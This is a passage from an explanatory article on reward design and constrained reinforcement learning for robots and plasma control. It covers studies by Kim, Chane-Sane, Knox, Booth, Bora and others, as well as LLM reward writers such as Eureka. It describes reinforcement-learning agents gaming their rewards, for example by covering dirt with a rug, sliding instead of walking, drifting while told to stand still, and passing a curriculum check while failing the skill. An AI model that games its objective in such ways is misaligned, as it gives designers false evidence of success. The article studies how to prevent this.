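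Their own study covered seven simulated robots, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to a 135-kilogram humanoid. The reward had three terms, for following a commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints handled the other requirements, including joint ranges, body contact, foot height and gait. Only the torque coefficient needed retuning between robots. After 1.6 billion training steps, every robot met every constraint in simulation.

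On real hardware, Kim and colleagues checked the three constraints that the robot's sensors could measure directly. Over about 25 minutes outdoors, the four-legged robot, Raibo, stayed well within all three limits. These limits apply to averages, though. The joint-angle cost counts each of Raibo's 12 joints as one-twelfth, and its limit is 0.025, so one joint could be out of range 30 percent of the time if the others never were. Raibo's measured joint-angle cost was 0.007.

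In *Constraints as Terminations*, Chane-Sane and colleagues turn constraint violations into a chance of losing all future reward. At each step, the code finds the worst violation relative to recent ones, converts it into a probability $\delta$, and multiplies the current and all later rewards by $1-\delta$. For a robot that earns 1 per step with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward is 100 if it never breaks a limit and about 6.5 if it breaks one at every step with $\delta = 0.125$.

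The robot keeps moving after a violation, so it can still learn how to recover. When Chane-Sane and colleagues cut off all future reward at the first violation, Solo-12 learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. They therefore penalized violations of most limits only lightly at first, raising the maximum $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

In simulation, the trained robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the paper's version of a rival method that penalises only the excess. The real robot also averaged 0.5 percent on stairs, a slope and a platform, and completed 79 percent of its attempts. It often didn't attempt to climb stairs sideways, which kept the torques low but left the task undone. In another version, which made following the commanded velocity a constraint, the robot completed 91 percent of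 its attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 percent of the time.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise losing future reward would be an advantage. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a related problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The multiplication shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 1.5 for energy, its total is −0.5, but a violation with $\delta = 0.5$ improves it to −0.25. They therefore rewrite every such penalty as a bounded, non-negative reward for good behaviour, so that a violation can only reduce the total. Their robot spent up to ten times less time outside its soft limits than one trained without constraints, and never broke a hard limit.

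### A robot with no reward at all

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and defined the whole task through constraints. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. The five kinds of constraint covered its final pose, falling over, body contact with the floor, the speed of its leg swings and its final tilt. Training adjusted a multiplier for each constraint, so nobody had to choose weights.

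In simulation, the body touched the floor 0.6 percent of the time, although the limit was zero. The fastest leg swing averaged 1.7 radians per second, within the limit of 2. The physical robot stood up from all 19 starting poses tested, without training on real data.

Ishihara and colleagues tested five hand-written rewards, and none made the simulated robot stand up properly. Each reward had only two terms, one for pose and one for falling, and the researchers limited their own method to two constraints for a fair comparison. They don't claim that no reward would work. They also concede that their method doesn't suit tasks such as walking as fast as possible, because the designer would have to set a numerical limit without knowing the top speed.

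Termination-based training and a PPO version of the Lagrangian method both failed on this task, but Huang and colleagues found that the PPO version worked best for a walking humanoid. In both studies, as in Kim's and Chane-Sane's, the best-performing method was one the researchers had adopted or invented, so these comparisons don't establish a general ranking.

### Do constraints reduce the work?

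Kim and colleagues give the most direct evidence that constraints need less tuning than reward terms. In a small example, they tried to stop a simulated robot from scraping its body and slipping, and to make it trot. They needed nine rounds of tuning with reward terms alone, partly because a strong penalty for slipping made the robot slower, and three with constraints, one for each problem. However, the same team chose the starting weights and decided when a result was good enough.

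Two complete designs were moved from Raibo to ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy, without retuning. The design with constraints still worked well. With the other, which had twelve reward terms, the robot walked poorly because some terms became much larger or smaller than they had been on Raibo.

However, the number of things to specify rose from twelve in the rewards-only design to fourteen, made up of three reward terms and eleven constraints. The table shows what remained in each robot study.

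| Study | Reward terms left | Limits to specify | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 11 constraints | All met in simulation |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | 1, for velocity | Over 60 constraints, with about ten thresholds | Torque limit broken 0.5% of the time |
| Ishihara and colleagues | 0 | 5 kinds of constraint | Nearly met |
| Huang and colleagues | 12 | 2 constraints | Both met in simulation |
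| Panchal and colleagues | 8 main terms | 4 limits each for upper and lower body | Arm commands changed 2.5 times more slowly |

These methods all start with a policy that breaks the limits and push it toward obeying them, so none of them enforces the limits throughout training.

Defenders of these methods can reply that a limit is easier to choose than a weight. A torque limit, for example, has a unit and comes from the motor's specifications. Kim and colleagues' software reads some limits directly from the file that describes the robot. Panchal and colleagues based their limits on the measured motion of an earlier policy. When Kim and colleagues doubled the reward coefficient for torque or smoothness, the trained robot still met all eleven limits, so a designer can adjust the reward without starting again.

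Other limits took more judgment. Kim and colleagues set the humanoid's hip range by watching online videos of the robot walking. Huang and colleagues had to search for an energy limit that their humanoid could meet. Each search took about four hours, and the limit depended on the robot's speed. None of the nine weights they tried for an ordinary energy penalty gave a good balance, whereas the constrained robot used 2.3 times less energy. But adding more constraints made training less stable, so they kept only two.

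A sensible limit can also be wrong in some situations. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted their robot to keep its body level, but a robot has to tilt to climb. With the style limits always on, the robot completed only 34 percent of its attempts at the obstacles, so they had to switch those limits off on rough ground. This required another threshold to define "rough".

### Hacking within the limits

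A limit blocks only what the designer thought to measure. A torque limit won't stop a HalfCheetah from sliding on its back if sliding needs little torque. A limit on torso angle would, but the designer would have to know about the slide or think to require an upright posture. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards still applies after most such restrictions, because the remaining policies usually still fill some volume of policy space.

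The October 2026 study *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* tests a robot meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin on a 5-by-5 grid. Its written reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug raises this reward as much as picking it up. The true reward counts only deliveries. When trained on the sensor's count plus a potential-based reward for approaching dirt or the bin, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

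The study then subtracted 2 for each piece covered and for any piece the robot still held when the episode ended. The robot trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two pieces. The study calls this a constraint, but the multiplier stays at 2 throughout, so it is a fixed penalty. Examples of proper cleaning also made up half of each training batch, and the study did not test the penalty without them. Both results come from single final runs on one layout.

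The study's own figures contradict its claim that the penalised robot no longer abandoned dirt. The study proves that the sensor's gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. The gain was 3 and the robot made two deliveries, so there was also one penalised event. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode holding a piece of dirt that the sensor counted as gone.

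A hard cap of zero on penalised events would require every piece of dirt that disappeared from the sensor's view to reach the bin, though a robot that never touched the dirt would also satisfy the cap. The study suggests ending the episode or masking actions once the robot reaches a cap, but this would not prevent the robot from leaving dirt undelivered, because the code registers undelivered dirt only at the last step. A shield could prevent this by blocking a pickup when too few steps remain to deliver the dirt.

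## How designers write rewards in practice

Constraints can replace part of a reward, but most robots and vehicles in published research still learn from a weighted sum that someone wrote and tuned by hand. Researchers have studied how people design these rewards by checking ones that others had published and by watching people write new ones.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained self-driving cars with reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from driving venues. For ten, they worked out the full reward and task, usually by writing to the authors. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only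 a warning.

| Check | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward hints at how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
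| Loopholes | The reward encourages a bad habit seen in trained policies | No blatant case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as crash damage and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the policy looked good | All 8 teams that described their process |
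| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the termination conditions or the time step | 9 of 10 papers |

Eight of the ten papers studied in depth used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. None separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. The lack of blatant loopholes is only partly reassuring, because a designer who tunes by trial and error would probably have caught them before publication.

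### A crash worth 501 points

The check on preference order needs only arithmetic. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another never leaves its parking space. Presumably nobody would prefer the crash. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress along its route and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. It takes away up to 0.00002 for collision damage, up to 2 for moving onto the sidewalk and up to 2 for moving into the wrong lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour and wrecks itself in the wrong lane at the halfway point earns

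$$500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car earns 0. Under this reward, the damage from a total wreck costs as much as stopping 0.02 millimetres short.

A crash penalty above about 500 would put these two drives in the right order, but it would not make the reward safe, because every real drive carries some risk. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The order is right. But a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages

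$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$$

so the reward still prefers it to staying parked.

One of the two published rewards with the right order has the same problem. It gives a car +1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash earns −10.1 and waiting until the time limit earns −1. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than waiting unless the car crashes on more than about one attempt in six. Without the time penalty, the threshold would be one in eleven.

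A drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often, or about once per kilometre, and still count as acceptable. The CARLA reward gives 1,003 for each safe kilometre, so its crash penalty would have to be about 2 million to hold a car to even the teenager's crash rate. Knox's slides warn that reward clipping could easily shrink a penalty that large.

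These figures depend on guesses about speeds and route lengths, but the guesses would have to be very wrong to reverse the comparison of 501 against 0. The figures also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.

A designer might defend a lenient crash penalty by arguing that a car that loses 2 million points per crash early in training will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting with a car that can already drive a little, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The small initial penalty then counts as shaping, and the full penalty still applies to the final policy.

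*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a score for how closely a reward's ranking of possible outcomes agrees with a person's. According to the paper, the score can mislead if people state preferences they don't really hold.

### Thirty people and a hungry agent

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error to see how the process goes wrong. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. All had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

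The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent counted as hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Thirst returned with 10 percent probability on each step. The true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. Participants wrote only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

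Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant ranked the four possible states from best to worst and assigned 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1.0 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

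When the food is nine steps from the water, for example, a trip to eat loses more reward than it gains. An agent that stays at the water receives about 0.3 per step. At the food it receives 1.0, which is 0.7 more, but it can eat for only about ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, so it gains about 7. It then receives −1.0 per step on the walk back instead of 0.3, which loses about 12 over nine steps. On most trips, the agent would also get thirsty before it reached the food.

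When designing rewards, most participants (83 percent) rated how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Nearly all (97 percent) also added reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the true score alone.

Booth and colleagues also asked whether people overfit their rewards by tuning them until they suit one algorithm but work badly with others. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task, then ranked the rewards by the true score. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of just 0.07, so a reward's rank at one setting barely predicted its rank at the other. One reward gave about 6 hunger-free steps per episode at 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. For 107 rewards written by participants, the correlations between rankings under different algorithms ranged from −0.08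 to 0.25.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since each score averaged only ten runs, but the gap between 6 and 47 persisted over 1,000 further runs. The disagreement also matters for the algorithm comparisons described earlier, because if engineers tuned a robot's reward using PPO, another algorithm starts at a disadvantage on it.

The evidence that the participants overfitted is weaker. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least when food and water were close, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward counted as better if it earned 20,000 more points over 5,000 episodes, or four more steps without hunger per episode. The test also ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen, so it cannot show that the final reward suited that algorithm particularly well. Some of the losses were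 still large. With a standard algorithm, one participant's discarded reward averaged about 28 hunger-free steps per episode, while the final reward averaged 0.2.

Both studies recommend writing two versions of the reward. One states what the designer wants and serves as the score. The other may contain any hints that help a particular algorithm learn. In a separate survey, 92 percent of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

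### A walking reward with 23 terms

Rewards for walking robots make the separation difficult, because they mix goals, safety limits and matters of style. A recent example comes from Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, who train one policy to control as many as 50 different simulated robots and then use its value network to improve the robots' bodies. All 50 share the same reward, with some terms scaled to the robot's size. At each step, the code first computes

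$$\tilde r = 2\,e^{-\lVert v - v^\star\rVert^2/0.25} + e^{-(\omega-\omega^\star)^2/0.25} + c\,(0.05 - P)$$

Here $v$ and $\omega$ are the robot's walking and turning speeds, the stars mark the commanded speeds, and $P$ is a weighted sum of 19 penalties. The final reward is

$$r = \max(\tilde r,\,0) + 0.05\,c$$

The two exponential terms pay up to 3 points for following the command. The two payments of 0.05 are "alive" terms, which the robot gets for every step until the episode ends. The number $c$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. (The code also multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, which changes nothing about the ranking of policies.)

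The penalties fall into six groups.

| Group | Number | What the penalties discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 5 | Bouncing, jolting, rocking, leaning and crouching |
| Joints | 5 | Odd postures, running into joint limits, fast or abrupt movement |
| Effort | 2 | High torque and wasted power |
| Commands | 2 | Jittery instructions to the motors |
| Self-collision | 1 | Body parts striking each other |
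| Feet | 4 | Very short steps, hopping, slipping and stamping |

A term's weight is a poor measure of its importance, because the terms have different units. Tilt has a weight of 10 and torque a weight of 0.0004, but a tilt of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) reduces the reward by 0.4 points, and a torque of 30 newton metres at every joint reduces it by 0.36.

A cheetah that slides on its back would score badly here, because once $c$ reaches 1, the tilt penalty alone for being upside down is about 99 points. Early in training the penalties are close to zero, so sliding at the right speed could still earn a good reward. Another rule guards against this by ending the episode if the trunk drops below 80 percent of its normal standing height. That limit falls as $c$ rises and reaches zero when the penalties reach full strength.

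### What the floor changes

The floor at zero helps most in the middle of this process. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and a clumsy robot earns 1 point for tracking while its penalties add up to 6. Then

$$\tilde r = 1 + 0.5 \times (0.05 - 6) \approx -2$$

Without the reward floor, the robot could avoid losing about 2 points per step by sinking to the ground and ending the episode, much as the agent learning to navigate a room learned to leave it. With the floor, it earns 0 plus an alive bonus of 0.025, so staying up is never worse than falling, however clumsy the robot is.

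The floor also gives the same zero reward to a robot with penalties of 10 and one with penalties of 100, so the reward doesn't reflect which is closer to walking. The slow start for $c$ reduces this problem because few robots should hit the floor while penalties are small.

The floor can also change which policy is best. Suppose a smooth gait earns 2.0 at every step, while a rougher gait earns 2.5 for nine steps and then lands so hard that the tenth scores −10. Without the floor, the rough gait averages 1.25 per step, less than the smooth one. With the floor, the hard landing counts as 0, so the rough gait averages 2.25 and scores higher. A violent step now loses the robot at most the reward it would otherwise have earned on that step. Designers who add a floor to keep untrained policies from learning to end episodes early should therefore limit brief, damaging events in some other way.

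*Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) trains a controller for a humanoid's legs and waist while the arms replay recorded human movements. The reward has 26 kinds of term, including six for following commands about speed, turning, torso height and torso angle. The robot loses 200 points when it falls or otherwise fails, as much as it could earn from 31 steps (about 0.6 seconds) of perfect tracking, and the total reward has no lower limit.

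A fixed penalty for falling leaves the negative rewards for bad steps unchanged, so the hard landing above would still count. But early in training, it discourages deliberate falls only if it is larger than the loss the robot expects from staying up. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty is between 100 and 300 points. If the robot expects to lose 1 point per step forever, its expected discounted loss is about 100, so it should stay up. If it expects to lose 3 per step, the loss is about 300, and falling is the better choice.

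Niu and colleagues state a purpose for every term in their reward, which makes the terms easier to question. One term rewards the robot for keeping its knees 27 centimetres apart, to stop them collapsing inward. By Knox's standards that is shaping, because knee spacing isn't a goal in itself. Other terms may conflict. The robot gains up to 1.5 points for bending its torso forward on command, by as much as 90 degrees, and loses up to 2 for tilting its base. The waist can do some of the bending, so the conflict may be mild. Niu and colleagues use this reward only to train a "teacher" policy, which has extra information from the simulator. The robot carries out its tasks with a second policy, trained to imitate the teacher.

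### A robot that would not stand still

Both designs reward speed tracking with a bell-shaped curve. Bora found a weakness in that choice while training a simulated humanoid on a laptop (*Beyond Reward Hacking*, 2026). The paper is a single-author case study of one robot and one training run.

When the command is to stand still, the tracking term at a drift speed $v$ is

$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second earns 0.85 of the full point. Bohlinger and Peters use the same $\sigma$, but their robots also learn to hold every joint in its default position when the commanded speed is zero. This probably discourages drifting.

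Bora's proof that drifting can pay takes two lines. Let $g(v)$ stand for everything else that drifting does to the return, such as making balance a little easier. The robot then maximises

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v)$$

The top of a bell curve is flat, so its slope at $v = 0$ is zero. The slope of $f$ there is therefore $g'(0)$, and if that is positive, a small drift earns more reward than standing still. A penalty proportional to speed, $-\lambda |v|$, can fix this because it has a corner at zero. The slope just above zero becomes $g'(0) - \lambda$, which is negative whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $g'(0)$, so standing still earns more than any small drift.

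The proof does not establish how fast the robot will drift. If $g$ is a straight line with slope $k$, small drifts settle at about $k\sigma^2/2$, so a weak incentive causes only slow drift. The slope would have to be about 1.4 to make a drift of 0.2 metres per second worthwhile. Bora used a penalty weight of 1.5, active only when the command was to stand still, and the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

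### A waist at its limit

Bora's second problem was that the training configuration for rough ground had no penalty term for the waist joint, because the configuration came from a robot that turns with its hips. The humanoid twisted its waist to the 45-degree limit and kept it there on every step.

A joint that is not in the reward can still affect the return indirectly, for example by shifting the robot's weight. If turning the joint further always helps a little, the best angle is the joint's limit. A penalty of $\mu(q-q_0)^2$ on the distance from a default angle $q_0$ prevents this, because the penalty grows faster the further the joint turns, while the indirect benefit does not. If the benefit has a constant slope $k$, the joint settles $k/(2\mu)$ from its default. The penalties on joint deviation in the two designs above have this effect. Bora instead gave the waist its own commanded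 angle and rewarded the robot for matching it.

The logged statistics did not reveal the problem. The twisted robot had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell in fewer episodes (2.8 percent compared with 5.3 percent). The two rewards contain different terms, so only the fall rates are strictly comparable. The twist may even have helped the robot walk, but the designer did not want it to walk with its body turned sideways, and the reward did not include that preference.

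### A curriculum that promoted a failure

A *curriculum* makes training harder as the learner improves. Bohlinger and Peters' number $c$ is a reward curriculum because it changes the weight of the penalties. It also widens the range of robot bodies. A command curriculum changes what the robot has to do. Bora's humanoid, for instance, received faster walking commands as it improved, up to 2 metres per second. Both kinds need a test for when to make training harder.

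In one stage, Bora's robot had to lift a leg while standing on the other. The code raised the required height whenever the average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, yet it passed every check, and the code raised the height seven times, as fast as the rules allowed. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees), but the logged average error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

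The average hid the failure because it covered ten joints over the whole movement. If one joint misses by $e$ for 30 percent of the time and the others are perfect, the average error is

$$\frac{0.3 \times e}{10} = 0.03\,e$$

The hip would have failed the test only if it had missed its target by more than 8 radians, which is more than a full turn. Checking for falls did not help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground seldom falls. Bora proposes testing the largest error among the joints that matter and checking that the foot has left the floor. He also suggests logging how often a test blocks promotion. A test that never does so may be fine if the skill is easy, but nobody has seen it detect a failure.

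Bora is partly right to describe the test as a proxy that can fail in the same way as a reward. The test did not detect what the reward had produced, but training did not push the robot to pass the test the way it pushes a robot to raise its reward.

The leg lift had a deeper fault that no reward could have fixed. The reference movement, which the robot was supposed to copy, put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied it exactly would have toppled. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none worked. The solution was to lean the supporting leg by 20 degrees in the reference movement and feed that movement directly to the joints, leaving the policy to make corrections.

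Curricula can also reset without anyone noticing. Saved copies of Bora's policy did not include the curriculum's level, so when he resumed training for a new stage, the top commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. Rewards from before and after the restart were not comparable, because the task was easier after it.

Even the final tests gave misleading results at first. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 percent of the simulated robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50 percent. All the robots had started together, so each push hit them all at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would not have removed this bias. Once the timing was random, stronger pushes caused more falls, as expected.

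### Plasma in a magnetic field

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known controllers outside robotics. The team trained a policy in simulation and then used it on TCV, an experimental tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once.

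A learned controller replaced a set of separately designed feedback loops, but people still specified much of the task. For each experiment, they set targets for the plasma's current, position and shape over time. They decided how large an error counted as good or bad on each measure, which converted errors in different units into scores between 0 and 1. They also chose a formula for combining the scores, which can give extra weight to the worst one. With a plain average, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.6, so a controller could make up for a badly placed plasma with an accurate current. A formula that heavily weights the worst score would give a result close to 0.3.

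Other choices concerned safety and the limits of the simulator. Training episodes ended with a penalty if, for example, coil currents went out of range. The designers also used rewards and termination conditions to keep the policy away from states the simulator modelled poorly. A conventional controller started the plasma before the learned one took over.

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) later made the reward less forgiving of small errors, along with other changes to the training. In simulation, these changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 percent and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. The researchers also tested the new controllers on TCV.

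A reward is easier to specify accurately for plasma control than for walking. Physicists can state the shape they want in centimetres and measure how closely the plasma matches it, so the written reward can stay close to the true one. Natural walking has no such measurement, which is why the walking rewards need so many penalties.

### What published rewards leave out

A published reward is the version its designers kept after discarding others. Booth and colleagues' participants tried an average of four rewards in an hour, on a task with only four numbers to choose. A team that works on a humanoid for months presumably tries many more, but researchers seldom describe the rewards they rejected or how those rewards failed. Bora is unusual in reporting how many of his changes failed (seven).

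Without the discarded versions of a reward function, a reader can't tell which terms are necessary. A penalty on foot slip may have fixed a serious problem, or it may have been carried over from an older configuration and never mattered. Removing terms one at a time would help settle this, but a reward with 23 terms would require 23 more training runs, and pairs of terms can interact. Language models can now write and test rewards much faster than people, which may make such checks more practical.

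Some papers give even less detail. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its humanoid's reward in a single sentence in the control section, naming four groups of terms but no weights. The brevity is understandable, since the paper is about where to put a robot's cameras. Xia, Yang and colleagues promise to release their software, but that code too will contain only the final weights.

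Knox and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that papers with incomplete reward descriptions also have worse rewards. It is clearer that incomplete descriptions make rewards risky to copy. Bora's humanoid ended up with a twisted waist because its configuration had no waist penalty. The configuration came from a robot that turned with its hips and did not need one.

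## Rewards learned from data or written by language models

Bora's configuration had no waist penalty only because it came from a robot that did not need one, so the missing penalty was not evidence that twisting was acceptable. Inverse reward design builds this kind of reasoning into the robot. Other methods spare the designer from writing the reward formula, either by having a language model write it or by fitting a neural network to human judgments and videos.

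### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that designers tend to write rewards that work in the environment they have in mind. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes the reward with only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later encounters lava.

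The method describes each route by its *features*, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Alice's weights produce some behaviour on her training map, with average features $\tilde\phi$. If the weights she really wants are $w$, the probability that she would write the reward she did is

$$P(\text{written reward}\mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

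Here $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is the true return of that behaviour, $\beta$ is higher for a more reliable designer, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every candidate $w$. Because the training map has no lava, the lava weight always multiplies zero, so every lava weight stays as probable as it was before Alice wrote anything.

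The robot still has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1, and the robot can reach the target in 6 steps across one lava cell or in 10 steps around it. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, so the shortcut scores −0.6 and the detour −1.0. If the true lava weight is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5, the shortcut scores −5.6, −0.6 or 4.4. The average is still −0.6, so a robot that plans for the average crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because the shortcut could score −5.6 while the detour always scores −1.0.

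In small simulated grids, worst-case planning reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. This made the inference harder, because the robot had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned on the sorted map and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

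The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up from 2018, lists what else the method takes as known: the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and the robot's behaviour under each.

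A person still writes the reward, and the method helps only if that reward works where the person tested it. If a cheetah slides on its back during training, the reward has already failed there, and the method would treat the sliding as evidence of what the designer wanted. The grid experiments involved no human designers. About half of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards that failed in some version of their own task.

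### Language models that write and test rewards

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements, such as joint angles. It writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each. The system then scores the policies on a separate *task metric*, such as forward speed or whether the robot completed the task. GPT-4 receives the code of the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, then writes 16 more. Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs.

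The model can use the record of separate reward terms to decide which ones to change. For instance, it can rescale a penalty that barely changes during training. When the model received only the task metric, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. In their detailed results, it matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83 percent, so the headline figure seems to include ties. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among many rewards using the same metric that decided the final comparison, but the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards. On the tasks where the researchers tried it, starting Eureka from the human reward worked better than using either Eureka or the human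 reward alone.

Later systems search more carefully. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree, so the search can return to an older idea that looks promising. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the model to invent unusual terms, stabilise the best reward, or combine two good ones.

Chang and colleagues compared the systems using the same language model. On their scale, 0 is the result of training directly on the task metric and 1 is the result of training on the human reward.

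| System | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The second column shows how much one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, affects the averages. The human reward scored 0.12 on that task's metric and R²E's scored 1.00, which counts as about 8 times the human reward's score. R²E's advantage over human rewards is much smaller on the other five tasks.

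Results also depend on the language model. In Gao and colleagues' tests on seven tasks, Eureka averaged 2.00 with GPT-4o but only 0.63 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, well below the score for human-written rewards. RF-Agent averaged 1.70 even with the smaller model. Each system could try up to 512 rewards for each of the harder two-handed tasks, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated training is expensive.

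### The metric that chooses the reward

These searches replace the hand-written reward, but they still need a metric to choose the best candidate. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this need Eureka's key limitation. For Ant, the metric is forward speed, so the search would keep a reward that taught Ant to slide quickly on its back.

Ma and colleagues' own experiment with a running humanoid shows that a metric can leave out something people want. A person watched the robot after each round and described in words what to change, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then compared videos of this robot with videos of one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the person's comments, although it ran a bit slower. Its gait was safer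 and more stable, qualities the person had asked for but the metric did not measure.

*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Text2Reward, a related system that also revises its code in response to human feedback. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

Language models can now write the metric as well. In a baseline experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra builds the simulated task and its evaluator, then writes and revises the rewards. This removes more manual work, but a mistake in the evaluator would affect which of the subsequent rewards is chosen.

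### What a real robot adds

Eureka worked only in simulation, where a robot can often score higher by overworking its motors. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) added a request for safe, smooth and stable movement to the prompt. It also automated *domain randomization*, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The system first tests how far each property can change before the policy fails, and the language model then picks which properties to vary and by how much.

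The team tested the results on a Unitree Go1, a physical four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Randomization | Average speed (m/s) |
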